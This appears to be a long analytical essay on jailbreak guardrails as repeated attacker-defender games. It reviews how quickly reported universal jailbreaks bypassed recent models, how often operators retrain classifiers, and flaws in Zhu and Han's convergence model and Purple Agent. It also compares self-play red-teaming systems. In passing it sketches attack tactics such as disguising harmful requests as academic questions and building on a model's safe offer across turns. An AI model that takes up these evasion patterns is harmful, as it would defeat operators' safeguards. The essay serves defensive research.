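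Jailbreak writers have shared techniques without this kind of coordination. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which tests weekly retraining of a jailbreak detector, describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Individuals uploaded prompts, and other users voted on whether they worked. Such a site helps attackers adapt faster, but it also concentrates them on a few popular prompts that operators can read too. A group trying to lead would have to limit its use of a technique to keep the guardrail from learning it. Such restraint seems more plausible in a narrow domain such as biological weapons, where one organised group could account for much of the harmful traffic.

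### How often guardrails and attacks change

Recent releases suggest that skilled attackers need hours or days to bypass a guardrail, while operators often need weeks to replace its classifier. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company was already changing how it disclosed some of the safeguards, and that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats. On 12 June, *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed the filters in under 48 hours.

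The US government had also learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass by 12 June, and on 30 June Anthropic announced a classifier trained to block it. Those 18 days don't show a normal cycle of attack and response, because export controls led the company to suspend the model for everyone on 12 June, which left attackers with nothing to adapt to. Anthropic now plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

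Much retraining has little to do with attackers. Anthropic needed several weeks to produce the less restrictive biology classifier it released on 7 August. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists filter updates on 25 May, 22 June, 20 July and 18 September 2026, at intervals of 28, 28 and 60 days. The July update concerned harmful content such as hate speech, and the other three included the jailbreak filter. All four entries mention false positives, but only the May entry mentions better protection against attacks.

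Operators can respond faster with simpler tools. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail at Cisco. Every night, the company automatically collects new reports of attacks. Its staff can write text-matching rules against some of them and deploy the rules without retraining a model. Retraining takes longer, partly because a new model may block requests that the old one allowed, so Cisco has to test it and release it gradually. Cisco can therefore update the rules in response to individual attacks, while the model stays in place long enough for attackers to adapt to it.

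The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These rounds don't show the attacks running out, but they ended at launch. The testers were also looking for any successful attack rather than settling on the most profitable one.

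OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it continues automated attacks on its own safeguards after release, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. The model behind a guardrail can also change while the safeguards stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of two models released with the same safeguards as in July. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported testing the new model against jailbreaks from earlier periods. Such tests make it harder for attackers to return to an old technique once the operator has moved on to newer ones, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers did when they went back to their innocent words.

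Attackers' speed varies widely between models and over time. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (December 2025) reported that the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak in tests had risen about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If attacks are this expensive, most attackers may adapt much more slowly than the few experts whose results make the news.

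In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attackers who adapted to twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The test covered one commitment by the defender and one reply by the attacker. Nobody retrained the defences and let the attackers respond again, so the test provides no evidence about whether the two sides would converge.

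These records suggest that an operator who updates a classifier every few weeks is slow enough to lead, at least against skilled attackers. But the records mostly measure the time to a first successful attack, while the theory of Zrnic and colleagues depends on how long attackers as a whole take to settle on a response.

An operator who waits for every attacker to adapt and then only refits the classifier still ends up at the stable point, so updating slowly isn't enough to make the operator a leader. A leader also has to use the waiting time to learn how attackers respond to different classifiers, and none of the updates described here involved comparing those responses.

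## A 2026 model in which guardrail and jailbreaks converge

Zhu and Han study repeated retraining of jailbreak guardrails. They give conditions under which a stable guardrail exists and retraining reaches it, and they run a simulation in which the guardrail and the jailbreaks both stabilize. But a sign in their formula for the attackers' goal makes attackers move their prompts away from the boundary they are trying to cross. With the sign reversed, retraining converges only if there is a limit to how well attackers can disguise a prompt.

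### A limit on errors

In most of the earlier models, the operator minimizes an average loss. Zhu and Han's operator has to keep the share of badly handled requests below a tolerance q, and chooses the filter with the lowest cost f(θ) among those that manage it. A requirement that only has to hold with a certain probability is a chance constraint. Let g(θ; x) measure how badly filter θ handles request x, with anything up to zero being acceptable. A stable filter θ_PS then

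minimizes f(θ) over all θ for which P[g(θ; x) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − q, with x drawn from D(θ_PS).

Traffic now determines which filters the operator may use, while the cost of each filter stays the same.

Zhu and Han start from a slightly different problem, in which each filter must meet the limit on the traffic it would itself cause. This is the Stackelberg leader's problem, and its solution is the performative optimum. They then switch to the stable version, the one retraining can find.

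An error limit is closer than an average loss to how evaluators judge guardrails, but this limit counts blocked benign requests and missed jailbreaks together. If 1% of requests are jailbreaks and the limit is 1%, a filter that passes every request meets it. A guardrail would need separate limits for benign and harmful requests.

### Whether a stable filter exists

For each deployed filter θ, let Φ(θ) be the set of lowest-cost filters that meet the limit on the traffic θ causes. A filter θ is stable if it belongs to Φ(θ). Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem from functions to rules that assign a set to each point, to prove that a stable filter exists.

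They assume that traffic reacts continuously to the filter, that some filter meets the limit on any traffic that can arise, and that no filter has a positive share of requests exactly at the edge of what is acceptable. The last assumption rules out attackers who all stop at the same threshold, the behavior that kept retraining from settling in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

Kakutani's theorem also requires each set Φ(θ) to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two best filters is also a best filter. Zhu and Han's proof doesn't establish this, and convexity often fails for chance constraints. Geng and Xie (2019) explain in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* that the filters that meet such a constraint usually form a non-convex set, even if each single request imposes a convex requirement.

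A small example shows that the gap matters. Let a filter have one weight between −1 and 1, with a cost of θ²/2, and let the tolerance be 6%. Any filter handles 90% of requests well. If the deployed weight is φ, another 5% of requests need a new weight of at least 0.5 + φ/4, and the last 5% need one of at most −0.5 + φ/4. The operator can therefore give up on one of these two groups but not on both. If φ is positive, serving the second group is cheaper, so the new weight is negative. If φ is negative, serving the first group is cheaper, so the new weight is positive. At φ = 0 the two options, 0.5 and −0.5, cost the same, but neither is 0. No weight reproduces itself, and retraining ends up alternating between 0.4 and −0.4. (Blurring the two requirements slightly, so that no requests sit exactly on an edge, doesn't change this.)

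The example satisfies every stated assumption of the existence theorem, so the theorem needs another assumption, such as convexity of the sets Φ(θ). The convergence theorem avoids this particular problem by assuming that any traffic has a single best filter.

### The contraction condition

If each mix of traffic has a single best filter, convergence works as it did for credit scoring, except that a constant K replaces the feedback ratio ρ and must be below 1. Like ρ, K grows with the sensitivity of traffic and shrinks with the curvature of the cost f. Sensitivity here is how much a change in the deployed filter can alter the share of requests that any given filter handles well.

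K also depends on how much slack the error limit leaves. Zhu and Han assume that a single filter would meet the limit, with some room to spare, on the traffic caused by every filter the operator might deploy. This is a strong assumption, because an operator who knew which filter it was could deploy it and stay within the error limit however attackers adapted.

The proof that K is finite also has a gap. It shows that moving the deployed filter by a distance h changes the lowest achievable cost by at most a multiple of h. For a strongly convex cost, that bounds the square of the distance between the two refitted filters, so the distance could be as large as a multiple of √h. When h is small, √h is far larger than h, so the argument doesn't give a contraction. The result may still hold in particular cases, as it does in some of the one-weight examples below. Zhu and Han neither calculate K for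 their guardrail nor show that it is below 1.

### Samples that grow slowly

The operator can't observe D(θ) directly, so in each round it collects a sample of labelled requests and finds the filter that minimizes its objective while handling all of them well. This is the scenario approach, an established method for chance constraints. Its advantage here is that the sampled problem is convex even when the original one isn't.

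The number of requests needed depends on the tolerance q, the number of weights d and the accepted risk β that the resulting filter breaks the limit. Geng and Xie give a convenient sufficient number,

N = (2/q)(ln(1/β) + d).

For a tolerance of 1% and a risk of 0.1%, that is about 1,800 requests for a filter with two weights and about 155,000 for one with 768, a common size for text embeddings. The guarantee covers only the traffic the sample came from, before attackers respond to the new filter.

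To converge exactly, Zhu and Han let the sample size grow in proportion to d plus the logarithm of the round number. This growth is slow enough to be practical, but the error also shrinks slowly. They estimate that the sampling error with N requests is on the order of √(d/N), so halving it takes four times as many requests. Once the logarithm makes up most of the sample size, an operator would have to wait until round 10,000 to halve the error from round 10.

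A more serious problem is that larger samples may lead to the wrong filter. The operator is allowed to mishandle a share q of requests, but the sampled filter has to handle every request in the sample. Geng and Xie point out that with very many samples the solution becomes robust to almost everything, and its error rate goes to zero instead of q. Suppose a filter with weight θ handles a request well if θm is at least 1, where m is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With a tolerance of 10%, the operator can ignore requests with m below 0.6, so the lowest adequate weight is 1/0.6 = 1.67. With ten samples, the smallest m is typically about 0.59, which gives a weight of about 1.7. With a thousand, it is about 0.501, which gives a weight of almost 2, further from the 1.67 the operator needs.

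The convergence proof for the sampled version assumes that the sampled filter approaches the exact one as N grows. Zhu and Han justify this by noting that the sampled filter very probably meets the limit, but a filter can meet the limit and still be much stricter than necessary. Retraining may still converge in such cases, but to a filter that is stable for a tolerance of zero. If no filter handles every possible request, a growing sample will eventually leave the operator with no solution.

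A known remedy is to discard some of the sampled requests before fitting. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) gives tight bounds on the error rate for one such procedure. In the example, discarding the tenth of the sample with the lowest m would bring the weight back towards 1.67 as the sample grows.

### Attackers as a single player

To connect the stable filter with game theory, Zhu and Han treat all attackers as one player. This player starts from a baseline distribution of requests and makes some requests more common and others rarer. The player gets a reward from requests that the filter treats favourably, and a penalty that grows as the new distribution moves further from the baseline. If the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the player multiplies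 each request's frequency by a factor that grows exponentially with the request's reward.

At a Nash equilibrium, the attackers' reweighting is a best response to the filter θ, so the resulting traffic is D(θ). The filter is also the operator's best response to that traffic, so θ belongs to Φ(θ), which is the definition of a stable filter. This argument requires attackers to have only one best response to each filter, or at least always to pick the same one. Otherwise the filter could be a best response to a reweighting other than the one attackers choose.

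Reweighting also can't create a kind of request with zero probability in the baseline. Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. The guardrail model below moves prompts to new positions, so it fits this framework only if the baseline already gives those positions some probability.

The equivalence pairs the stable filter with an attacker, but retraining itself doesn't require a model of the attacker. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) instead models the attacker's search for prompts explicitly.

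### The guardrail and its simulation

The guardrail in the 2026 paper is a fast first filter that works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a prompt. Zhu and Han cite research suggesting that a linear function can separate harmful from harmless prompts in this form. Let x now be the embedding alone, and let y be its label, +1 for benign and −1 for malicious. The filter's score is θ·x, with positive scores for prompts that look benign, and it handles a prompt well if

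yθ·x ≥ 1.

A benign prompt thus needs a score of at least 1, and a malicious one a score of at most −1. The function to be minimized, f, is ‖θ‖²/2. Since a prompt with a score of 1 lies 1/‖θ‖ from the boundary, the smallest weights that meet these requirements leave the widest gap between the two kinds of prompt. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, work on the same principle. The filter has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin.

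An attacker starts with an openly malicious prompt at x₀ and rewrites it to get a better score, but loses some of the original meaning as the prompt moves away from x₀. In Zhu and Han's example, the attacker moves the prompt by a distance of

‖θ‖/(λ + κ‖θ‖).

A higher λ makes attackers respond less to small weights. However large the weights are, the distance can never exceed 1/κ. This formula implies that the marginal cost of moving a prompt a distance s is λs/(1 − κs), which becomes infinite at s = 1/κ. The paper's general requirements for the cost don't imply this limit. They also allow a cost that grows with the square of the distance, as for Brückner and Scheffer's email senders, and the distance then grows without limit as the weights increase.

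Like the credit applicants, this attacker benefits from any improvement in the score, even if the guardrail still blocks the prompt. This helps explain why retraining can converge.

The simulation trains such a filter on text embeddings, then alternates between mutating the malicious prompts and refitting the filter. One figure shows the boundary and the two groups of prompts over successive rounds, with the malicious group moving up and to the right after the first filter is deployed. A second figure shows the weights approaching a fixed point within a few rounds, alongside the sample size, which grows by design.

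These plots show that the procedure can converge when simulated attackers follow a fixed rule. They don't show how well the guardrail works, because a filter's weights can stop changing while it misses every jailbreak, as happened with the marker filter when jailbreaks were 1% of traffic. Zhu and Han don't report the guardrail's detection rate or false-positive rate, name the dataset, or compare the guardrail with another method. The simulation also included no human attackers and no traffic from a deployed model. In deployment, an operator would first have to find and label the jailbreaks that got through.

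### The sign of the attacker's objective

In the notation used here, the March 2026 version of the paper has attackers maximize

yθ·x − c(‖x − x₀‖),

where c is the cost of moving the prompt. For a malicious prompt y is −1, so the attacker is trying to make θ·x as low as possible. But low scores are the ones that the guardrail blocks. The best response under this formula is to move the prompt deeper into the blocked region, and to pay for doing so.

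The error carries over into the next steps. Zhu and Han derive that adaptation adds a positive amount to yθ·x, so every prompt becomes easier to classify correctly after its sender adapts. But their text describes attackers disguising malicious requests as academic or hypothetical questions, which would make them harder to classify correctly. An attacker who wanted to evade the filter would maximize θ·x minus the cost, and adaptation would subtract the same amount from yθ·x.

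The paper doesn't link to its simulation code, so readers can't directly check which formula it used. If malicious prompts moved towards the benign group in the simulation, the code had the right sign and only the text is wrong. Either way, the sign matters for the theory because the two signs can lead to opposite conclusions about convergence.

### Three attackers and one weight

We can compare them using a filter with a single weight θ. Benign prompts start at +1 and malicious ones at −1, in equal numbers, and the tolerance is well below one half. Spreading each group out slightly gives much the same results. A prompt that moves travels a distance of s(θ) = θ/(λ + κθ).

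With the printed sign, which the paper's formula applies to both classes, benign prompts move to 1 + s(θ) and malicious ones to −1 − s(θ). Refitting gives

new θ = 1/(1 + s(θ)).

If malicious prompts evade the filter instead, and benign users leave theirs alone, the malicious prompts move to −1 + s(θ). As long as they stay below zero, refitting gives

new θ = 1/(1 − s(θ)).

If they reach zero, no positive weight gives them a score of −1, and a negative weight would misclassify the benign prompts. The table starts each sequence from a weight of 0, which is effectively no filter.

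| Round | Printed sign, λ = κ = 0.5 | Evasion, λ = κ = 0.5 | Costlier evasion, λ = κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | no feasible filter | 1.333 |
| 3 | 0.6 | – | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.571 | – | 1.412 |
| Stable weight | 0.577 | none | 1.414 |

With the sign as printed, the filter's weight settles at 0.577 because attackers help the filter by moving malicious prompts from −1 to −1.732. A small weight is then enough to score those prompts at −1. If only malicious prompts moved this way, the weight would settle at 1 in the first round, because the benign prompts would determine it.

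With the sign reversed and the same λ and κ, the first filter has a weight of 1. Attackers respond by moving their prompts from −1 to the boundary at 0, which leaves the operator with nothing to deploy.

Part of this failure comes from the missing constant term, without which the operator can't move the boundary towards the benign prompts. With a constant term, refitting depends on the distance between the two groups, 2 − s(θ), and gives a weight of 2/(2 − s(θ)). For λ = κ = 0.5, the new weight is exactly θ + 1. Starting from 0, the weight therefore goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, while the malicious prompts get ever closer to the benign ones. A feasible filter exists in every round, but no stable one does, and an operator with an upper limit on the weights eventually has no feasible filter left.

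When evasion is harder, with λ = κ = 2, retraining converges to a weight of 1.414 even without a constant term. Attackers can then move a prompt by at most 0.5, so it never gets past −0.5. A weight of 2 would give even that prompt a score of −1, so it meets the limit whatever attackers do. The convergence theorem assumes that such a filter exists. An operator could deploy it at once and never retrain it. Retraining arrives at a lower weight, but every positive weight in this example blocks the same prompts.

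### Which assumption does the work

The three sequences in the table don't show whether the difference comes from how strongly attackers react at first or from how far they can move a prompt. Keeping λ at 0.5 and raising κ from 0.5 to 2 separates the two. Attackers then react just as strongly to a small weight as in the failing case, but they can't move a prompt by more than 0.5. Retraining goes through 1, 1.667 and 1.769 and converges to 1.781.

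Whether K is below 1 doesn't predict this difference. In both cases, a small difference between two filters near a weight of 0 doubles after refitting, so no K below 1 works for the whole range of weights. The same is true of the sequence with the printed sign, which also converges. K below 1 is sufficient for convergence, as ρ below 1 was, but convergence in these examples depends on attackers never moving their prompts so far that no adequate filter remains.

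Retraining can also converge without a strict limit on the distance. With κ = 0.5 and λ = 3, attackers could move a prompt by almost 2 if the weights were high enough, but at low weights it isn't worth the effort. Starting from 0, retraining converges to a weight of 2. A weight of 3 is also stable, but retraining that starts near it moves away. Starting from 4, retraining produces weights of 5 and then 11, after which no filter is feasible. Whether the guardrail converges can therefore depend on how aggressive the first version was, even against the same attackers.

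This weakens but doesn't refute Zhu and Han's case for doing without an attacker model. They are right that retraining itself never uses λ or κ. The theorem requires only bounds on the attackers' behaviour, whereas a Stackelberg leader must know their response well enough to optimize against it. If attackers are varied and keep finding new methods, a bound is easier to justify than an exact formula.

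But the operator still has to know that the bounds hold, and the bounds concern filters that nobody has deployed. In the example, traffic before the first filter looks the same for every λ and κ, and the first filter always has a weight of 1, so sampling can't rule out the failure beforehand. Sampling after deployment shows whether malicious prompts have moved to −0.75, as with λ = κ = 2, or to 0, as with λ = κ = 0.5.

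For a language model, the limit on disguise would have to come from the attacker's need for a useful answer. A request rewritten to look exactly like an ordinary chemistry question may get only an ordinary chemistry answer. If attackers can hide their purpose completely and still get the harmful information, benign and malicious prompts overlap in the embedding space, and no linear filter on single prompts can meet a strict error limit. An operator could investigate this before retraining by measuring how much useful harmful content remains in the answers as the prompts become more like benign ones.

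## Defences that simulate the attacker in advance

In the fixed-point guardrail model, the operator deploys a filter and samples the resulting traffic to learn how attackers respond. A Stackelberg leader needs this information before deploying anything. One way to get it is to build an artificial attacker, let it attack the defence, and fix the weaknesses it finds. Han and Zhu tried this in 2025 with the Purple Agent, a system that searches for jailbreaks as an attacker would and then blocks prompts similar to those it finds. Other groups train attacker and defender models against each other.

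### A map of dangerous prompts

Han and Zhu describe a conversation as a game tree, in which each branch is a prompt or a reply and each path ends in a jailbreak, a blocked request or a safe exchange. The attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1 for a jailbreak, and both get 0 for any other outcome.

The tree lets the defender look several turns ahead. In one example, a user asks the model to play a character, and the model declines but offers something safer. This avoids a jailbreak for now, but the user can build on the offer in the next prompt and get a harmful answer. A defender who works backwards from the end of the tree would reject the first prompt outright.

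Nobody can write out the tree for all possible prompts, so the Purple Agent explores part of it with a search method from robot motion planning. The search repeatedly generates variants of earlier prompts and sends them to the language model. After each harmless reply, the agent also simulates follow-up prompts that an attacker might try next. It stores every prompt that leads to a jailbreak in either the conversation or the simulation. It then blocks any prompt whose embedding is within a distance of 0.35 of a stored prompt's embedding, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94.

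### Committing to a policy

Han and Zhu call the defender the leader because in each round it replies first and the attacker then reacts. But the user's prompt starts the conversation, so every reply is also a reaction, and who moves first in a round depends on where one starts counting. A guardrail can therefore lead only by committing to a policy, a rule that fixes its reply to every possible prompt and history, before the attacker writes anything.

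The Purple Agent's whole procedure, including how it adds to its memory, is such a policy. A Stackelberg leader would also choose its policy by comparing how attackers would respond to different ones, but Han and Zhu set the blocking rule and its distance by hand.

Leading brings no advantage in this game. The game is zero-sum, both sides see every move, and a defender who rejects everything gets 0, the best possible payoff. There is no penalty for blocking a benign request, so a guardrail that blocks all traffic is an exact solution.

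### One success in five

Han and Zhu don't consider this solution. They call the exact equilibrium intractable to compute because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, and instead define a local ε-equilibrium around the current prompt. Let v be the attacker's payoff from that prompt and v̄ the average payoff from sampled variants of it. If the current prompt fails, so that v = 0, the condition is

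v̄ ≤ v + ε.

With ε = 0.05, at most 5% of the sampled variants may succeed.

An ε-equilibrium normally means that no deviation gains a player more than ε, but this condition limits only the average gain. An attacker needs only one successful variant to raise their payoff from 0 to 1. If 5% of variants succeed, an attacker who tries 20 independently has a 64% chance of finding at least one that succeeds.

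Han and Zhu tested the defence against two automated attackers. The stronger one concentrates on the most promising lines of attack, and the table shows its average number of jailbreaks over five runs against the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Rounds | No defence | Purple Agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence helps, but proportionally less as the attack goes on. Going from 100 to 200 rounds adds 32.6 jailbreaks without the defence and 21.7 with it, even though the agent has the most stored prompts by then. The success rate rises from 10% over 50 rounds to 20% over 200, which suggests that the attacker isn't running out of profitable deviations.

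On three other models, with 100 rounds, jailbreaks fell from 31.0 to 18.0 (Qwen-Plus), from 36.0 to 23.4 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and from 33.8 to 27.2 (Llama-3.1-70B). The difference for Llama is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so with five runs it could be due to chance.

Han and Zhu base their claim of a robust local equilibrium on a plot of the successful prompts, which form dense clusters without the defence and isolated points with it. But the blocking rule guarantees this separation, because once the agent has stored a jailbreak, it blocks every prompt within a distance of 0.35. The plot is compatible with low ε around known jailbreaks, but the counts suggest that the attacker can still find many others further away.

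The simulation also contributes less than the totals suggest. At 200 rounds, the agent made about 19 blocks per run against the stronger attacker, and half of them were due to jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Han and Zhu sent no benign traffic through the defence, so its false-positive rate is unknown, although they take the low number of blocks as a sign of precision.

### Training both sides

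The Purple Agent adds to a list of prompts but leaves the underlying models unchanged. Four other systems train the defender. In three of them, the defender is the language model itself, which learns to refuse harmful requests. The fourth, DARWIN, trains a separate guardrail.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both attacker and defender. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the model acts as the attacker to rewrite a harmful or benign request, then as the defender to answer it. A separate classifier judges the result. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful request or refuses a benign one, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

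Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender in a system called AdvGame, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum game, because an attacker that scores whenever the defender fails can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker scores only by getting the defender to treat a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

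*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but updates only one at a time. The defender trains against a frozen attacker for 15 steps, then the attacker trains against a frozen defender, and so on.

In Qi, Wu and colleagues' *DARWIN* (2026), the attacker is a growing collection of rewriting strategies. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker uses the strategies collected so far against the current guardrail, which then trains on the resulting prompts. Of the four, this comes closest to repeated retraining. Each round has only 500 training examples and starts from the previous version's weights, so an update is probably more like a small step than a full refit.

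| System | Order of updates | Equilibrium | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Both roles at once | Nash, zero-sum | Defender becomes safe against its own attacks |
| AdvGame | Both models at once | Nash, not zero-sum | Stable or erratic, depending on the learning method |
| MAGIC | Defender, then attacker | Subgame-perfect | Success rates level off |
| DARWIN | Attacker, then guardrail | None | Both sides keep improving |

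### Safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their basic game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. Suppose some prompt would get an unsafe reply, which gives the defender −1. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy wouldn't be a best response.

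Wen and colleagues object that random replies from the defender guarantee safety only on average. They use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any reply the defender might give is then safe, because the defender can always refuse and an unsafe reply scores lower than a refusal. This proof needs no assumption about how the attacker behaves. In their game, the attacker moves first and anticipates the reply, so the attacker is formally the leader.

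Neither theorem shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that theirs is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". The difficulty is getting a network that learns from a limited number of prompts to respond well to all the others.

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each model can choose its output for every input separately. Their argument assumes that the defender's best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. If so, the defender would find its best policy, the attacker would find the best response to it, and neither would have a reason to change again.

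The assumption fails if a harmful and a benign request can lead to the same prompt. The best reply then depends on what share of the prompt's senders are attackers, just as the marker filter's best weight depends on its traffic. A real network also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning a better reply to one can change its replies to others.

### Curves that level off

During Self-RedTeam's training, the defender starts out weak and improves until nearly all its replies are safe, while the attacker succeeds less and less often. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks reached near-perfect scores even sooner but did worse on new attacks, so its rapid convergence was a sign of overfitting. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 51% of the time against the defender trained on fixed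 attacks and 27% of the time against the one trained through self-play.

Wen and colleagues pitted attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, the defenders caught up, and attack success rates levelled off. They conclude that the game came to "gradually stabilize and reach an equilibrium". Success rates would level off at an equilibrium, but they could also level off because this particular attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attack.

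Another of their tests suggests that the defender had become specialized in resisting the attacker it trained with. They compared that attacker with an untrained one on 600 harmful requests, letting each rewrite a request only once. Training raised the attacker's success rate on all four outside models, for instance from 37% to 58% on the model the defender had started from. Against the defender it trained with, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. The difference is only nine requests and may be chance, but at an equilibrium the trained attacker should be the best one available against this defender, and here it did no better than the untrained one.

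AdvGame's results show that whether training settles down also depends on the learning method. Two versions that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers trained smoothly. A third, which learns from numerical scores, fluctuated, and its defender got worse. Training curves can also be misleading. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time during otherwise identical training, the curves looked better because the same judge produced them, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 30.8%.

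AdvGame also generates its training conversations with a moving average of recent model versions. Without the averaging, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% with it. The averaging resembles the damping that lets the marker filter settle when the operator refits it to a mixture of old and new traffic, except that AdvGame averages both the attacker and the defender.

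The evidence is mixed on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. Freezing AdvGame's attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. Freezing MAGIC's attacker lowered it from 19.8% to 12.7%. However, MAGIC's defender then answered only 81% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 94.5% after full training. For MAGIC, the main benefit of an adapting attacker seems to have been fewer unnecessary refusals.

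### A guardrail against a growing stock of attacks

In DARWIN, the attacker and the guardrail both kept improving and didn't settle. Qi and colleagues saved both at several stages, as the attacker's collection grew from 50 to 200 strategies, and tested the saved versions against each other. Each side's later versions did better against the other side's early versions. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. Because the guardrail kept its resistance to earlier attacks, the two sides didn't cycle as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where spammers returned to their old innocent words.

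The guardrail also improved against kinds of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage and 26% of the time against the one from the 200-strategy stage. Qi and colleagues used the same test prompts for every guardrail, so the prompts were not adapted to the version under test. They describe the overall pattern as a "recurring attack-defense gap".

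They do not invoke an equilibrium, and there is little reason to expect one while the attacker's collection of strategies grows. The attacker takes new strategies from public sources as well as from its own failures, so its prompts would change even if the guardrail stayed the same. In performative prediction terms, the distribution map changes from round to round.

On nine sets of harmful prompts, DARWIN's initial guardrail detects 84.7% on average, and its final version detects 95.0%. When Qi and colleagues stopped the attacker from using the current guardrail's responses to develop and select its strategies, the final figure was 91.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on this feedback. The feedback mattered more for the unfamiliar attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without it and 26% with it.

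The final guardrail allows nearly all ordinary benign questions but blocks 20% of the harmless requests in a set designed to resemble harmful ones.

### Attackers outside the simulation

The table gives attackers' success rates against MAGIC's smaller Qwen defender, which has 7 billion parameters. It covers the attacker used in the defender's training and several others that were not.

| Attacker | Original model | MAGIC defender |
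|---|---|---|
| Its training partner, one rewrite per request | 58% | 9% |
| Five published automated attacks | 44–75% | 11–55% |
| Conversations of several turns, ten plans per request | 95% | 85% |
| DARWIN's attacker, up to 60 queries per request | not reported | 100% |

The first three rows come from Wen and colleagues and the last from Qi and colleagues. The tests used different requests and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the rows don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Still, the training partner's 9% success rate was a poor guide to what other attackers could achieve. DARWIN's attacker needed fewer than three queries on average, so being allowed more attempts probably explains little of its success. If MAGIC reached an equilibrium, it held only against attacks that its own attacker could produce.

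AdvGame's robustness carried over better to outside attackers. Two that write readable text succeeded against its defenders 7% to 13% of the time, about as often as AdvGame's own attacker. A third, which produces unreadable strings, succeeded about 25% of the time. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only on readable attacks, so the defence worked best against attackers that resembled the simulated one. Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks only from 88% to 80%.

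*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for what happens when a leader plans for the wrong situation. The leader predicts a state ŝ and commits to the policy θ(ŝ) that would be best if the prediction were right. The follower responds to the true state s. The leader's actual payoff is then

U(θ(ŝ), BR(θ(ŝ), s), s),

where BR is the follower's best response. The paper's example is a game ranger who plans patrols from a prediction of where the elephants are, while the poachers know where they really are. For a guardrail, the state would include what attackers want, what they can do and how much effort each change costs them. Further training against a simulated attacker can bring the policy closer to the best one for ŝ, but it doesn't bring ŝ any closer to s.

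With the marker filter, retraining can converge in simulation but cycle after deployment. If the simulated attackers adapt with k = 0.5, retraining against them settles at a weight of 0.667, with a predicted loss of −0.222. If real attackers adapt with k = 2, they all drop the marker at that weight, and the actual loss is +0.222. Refitting to the real traffic then starts the usual k = 2 cycle, in which the weight alternates between 0 and 1.

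In this example, overestimating how easily attackers adapt does much less harm than underestimating it. If the operator simulates attackers with k = 2 and takes small enough steps, training settles at a weight of 0.333. Against real attackers with k = 0.5, this weight gives a loss of −0.222, the same as at the real stable point, and further retraining converges.

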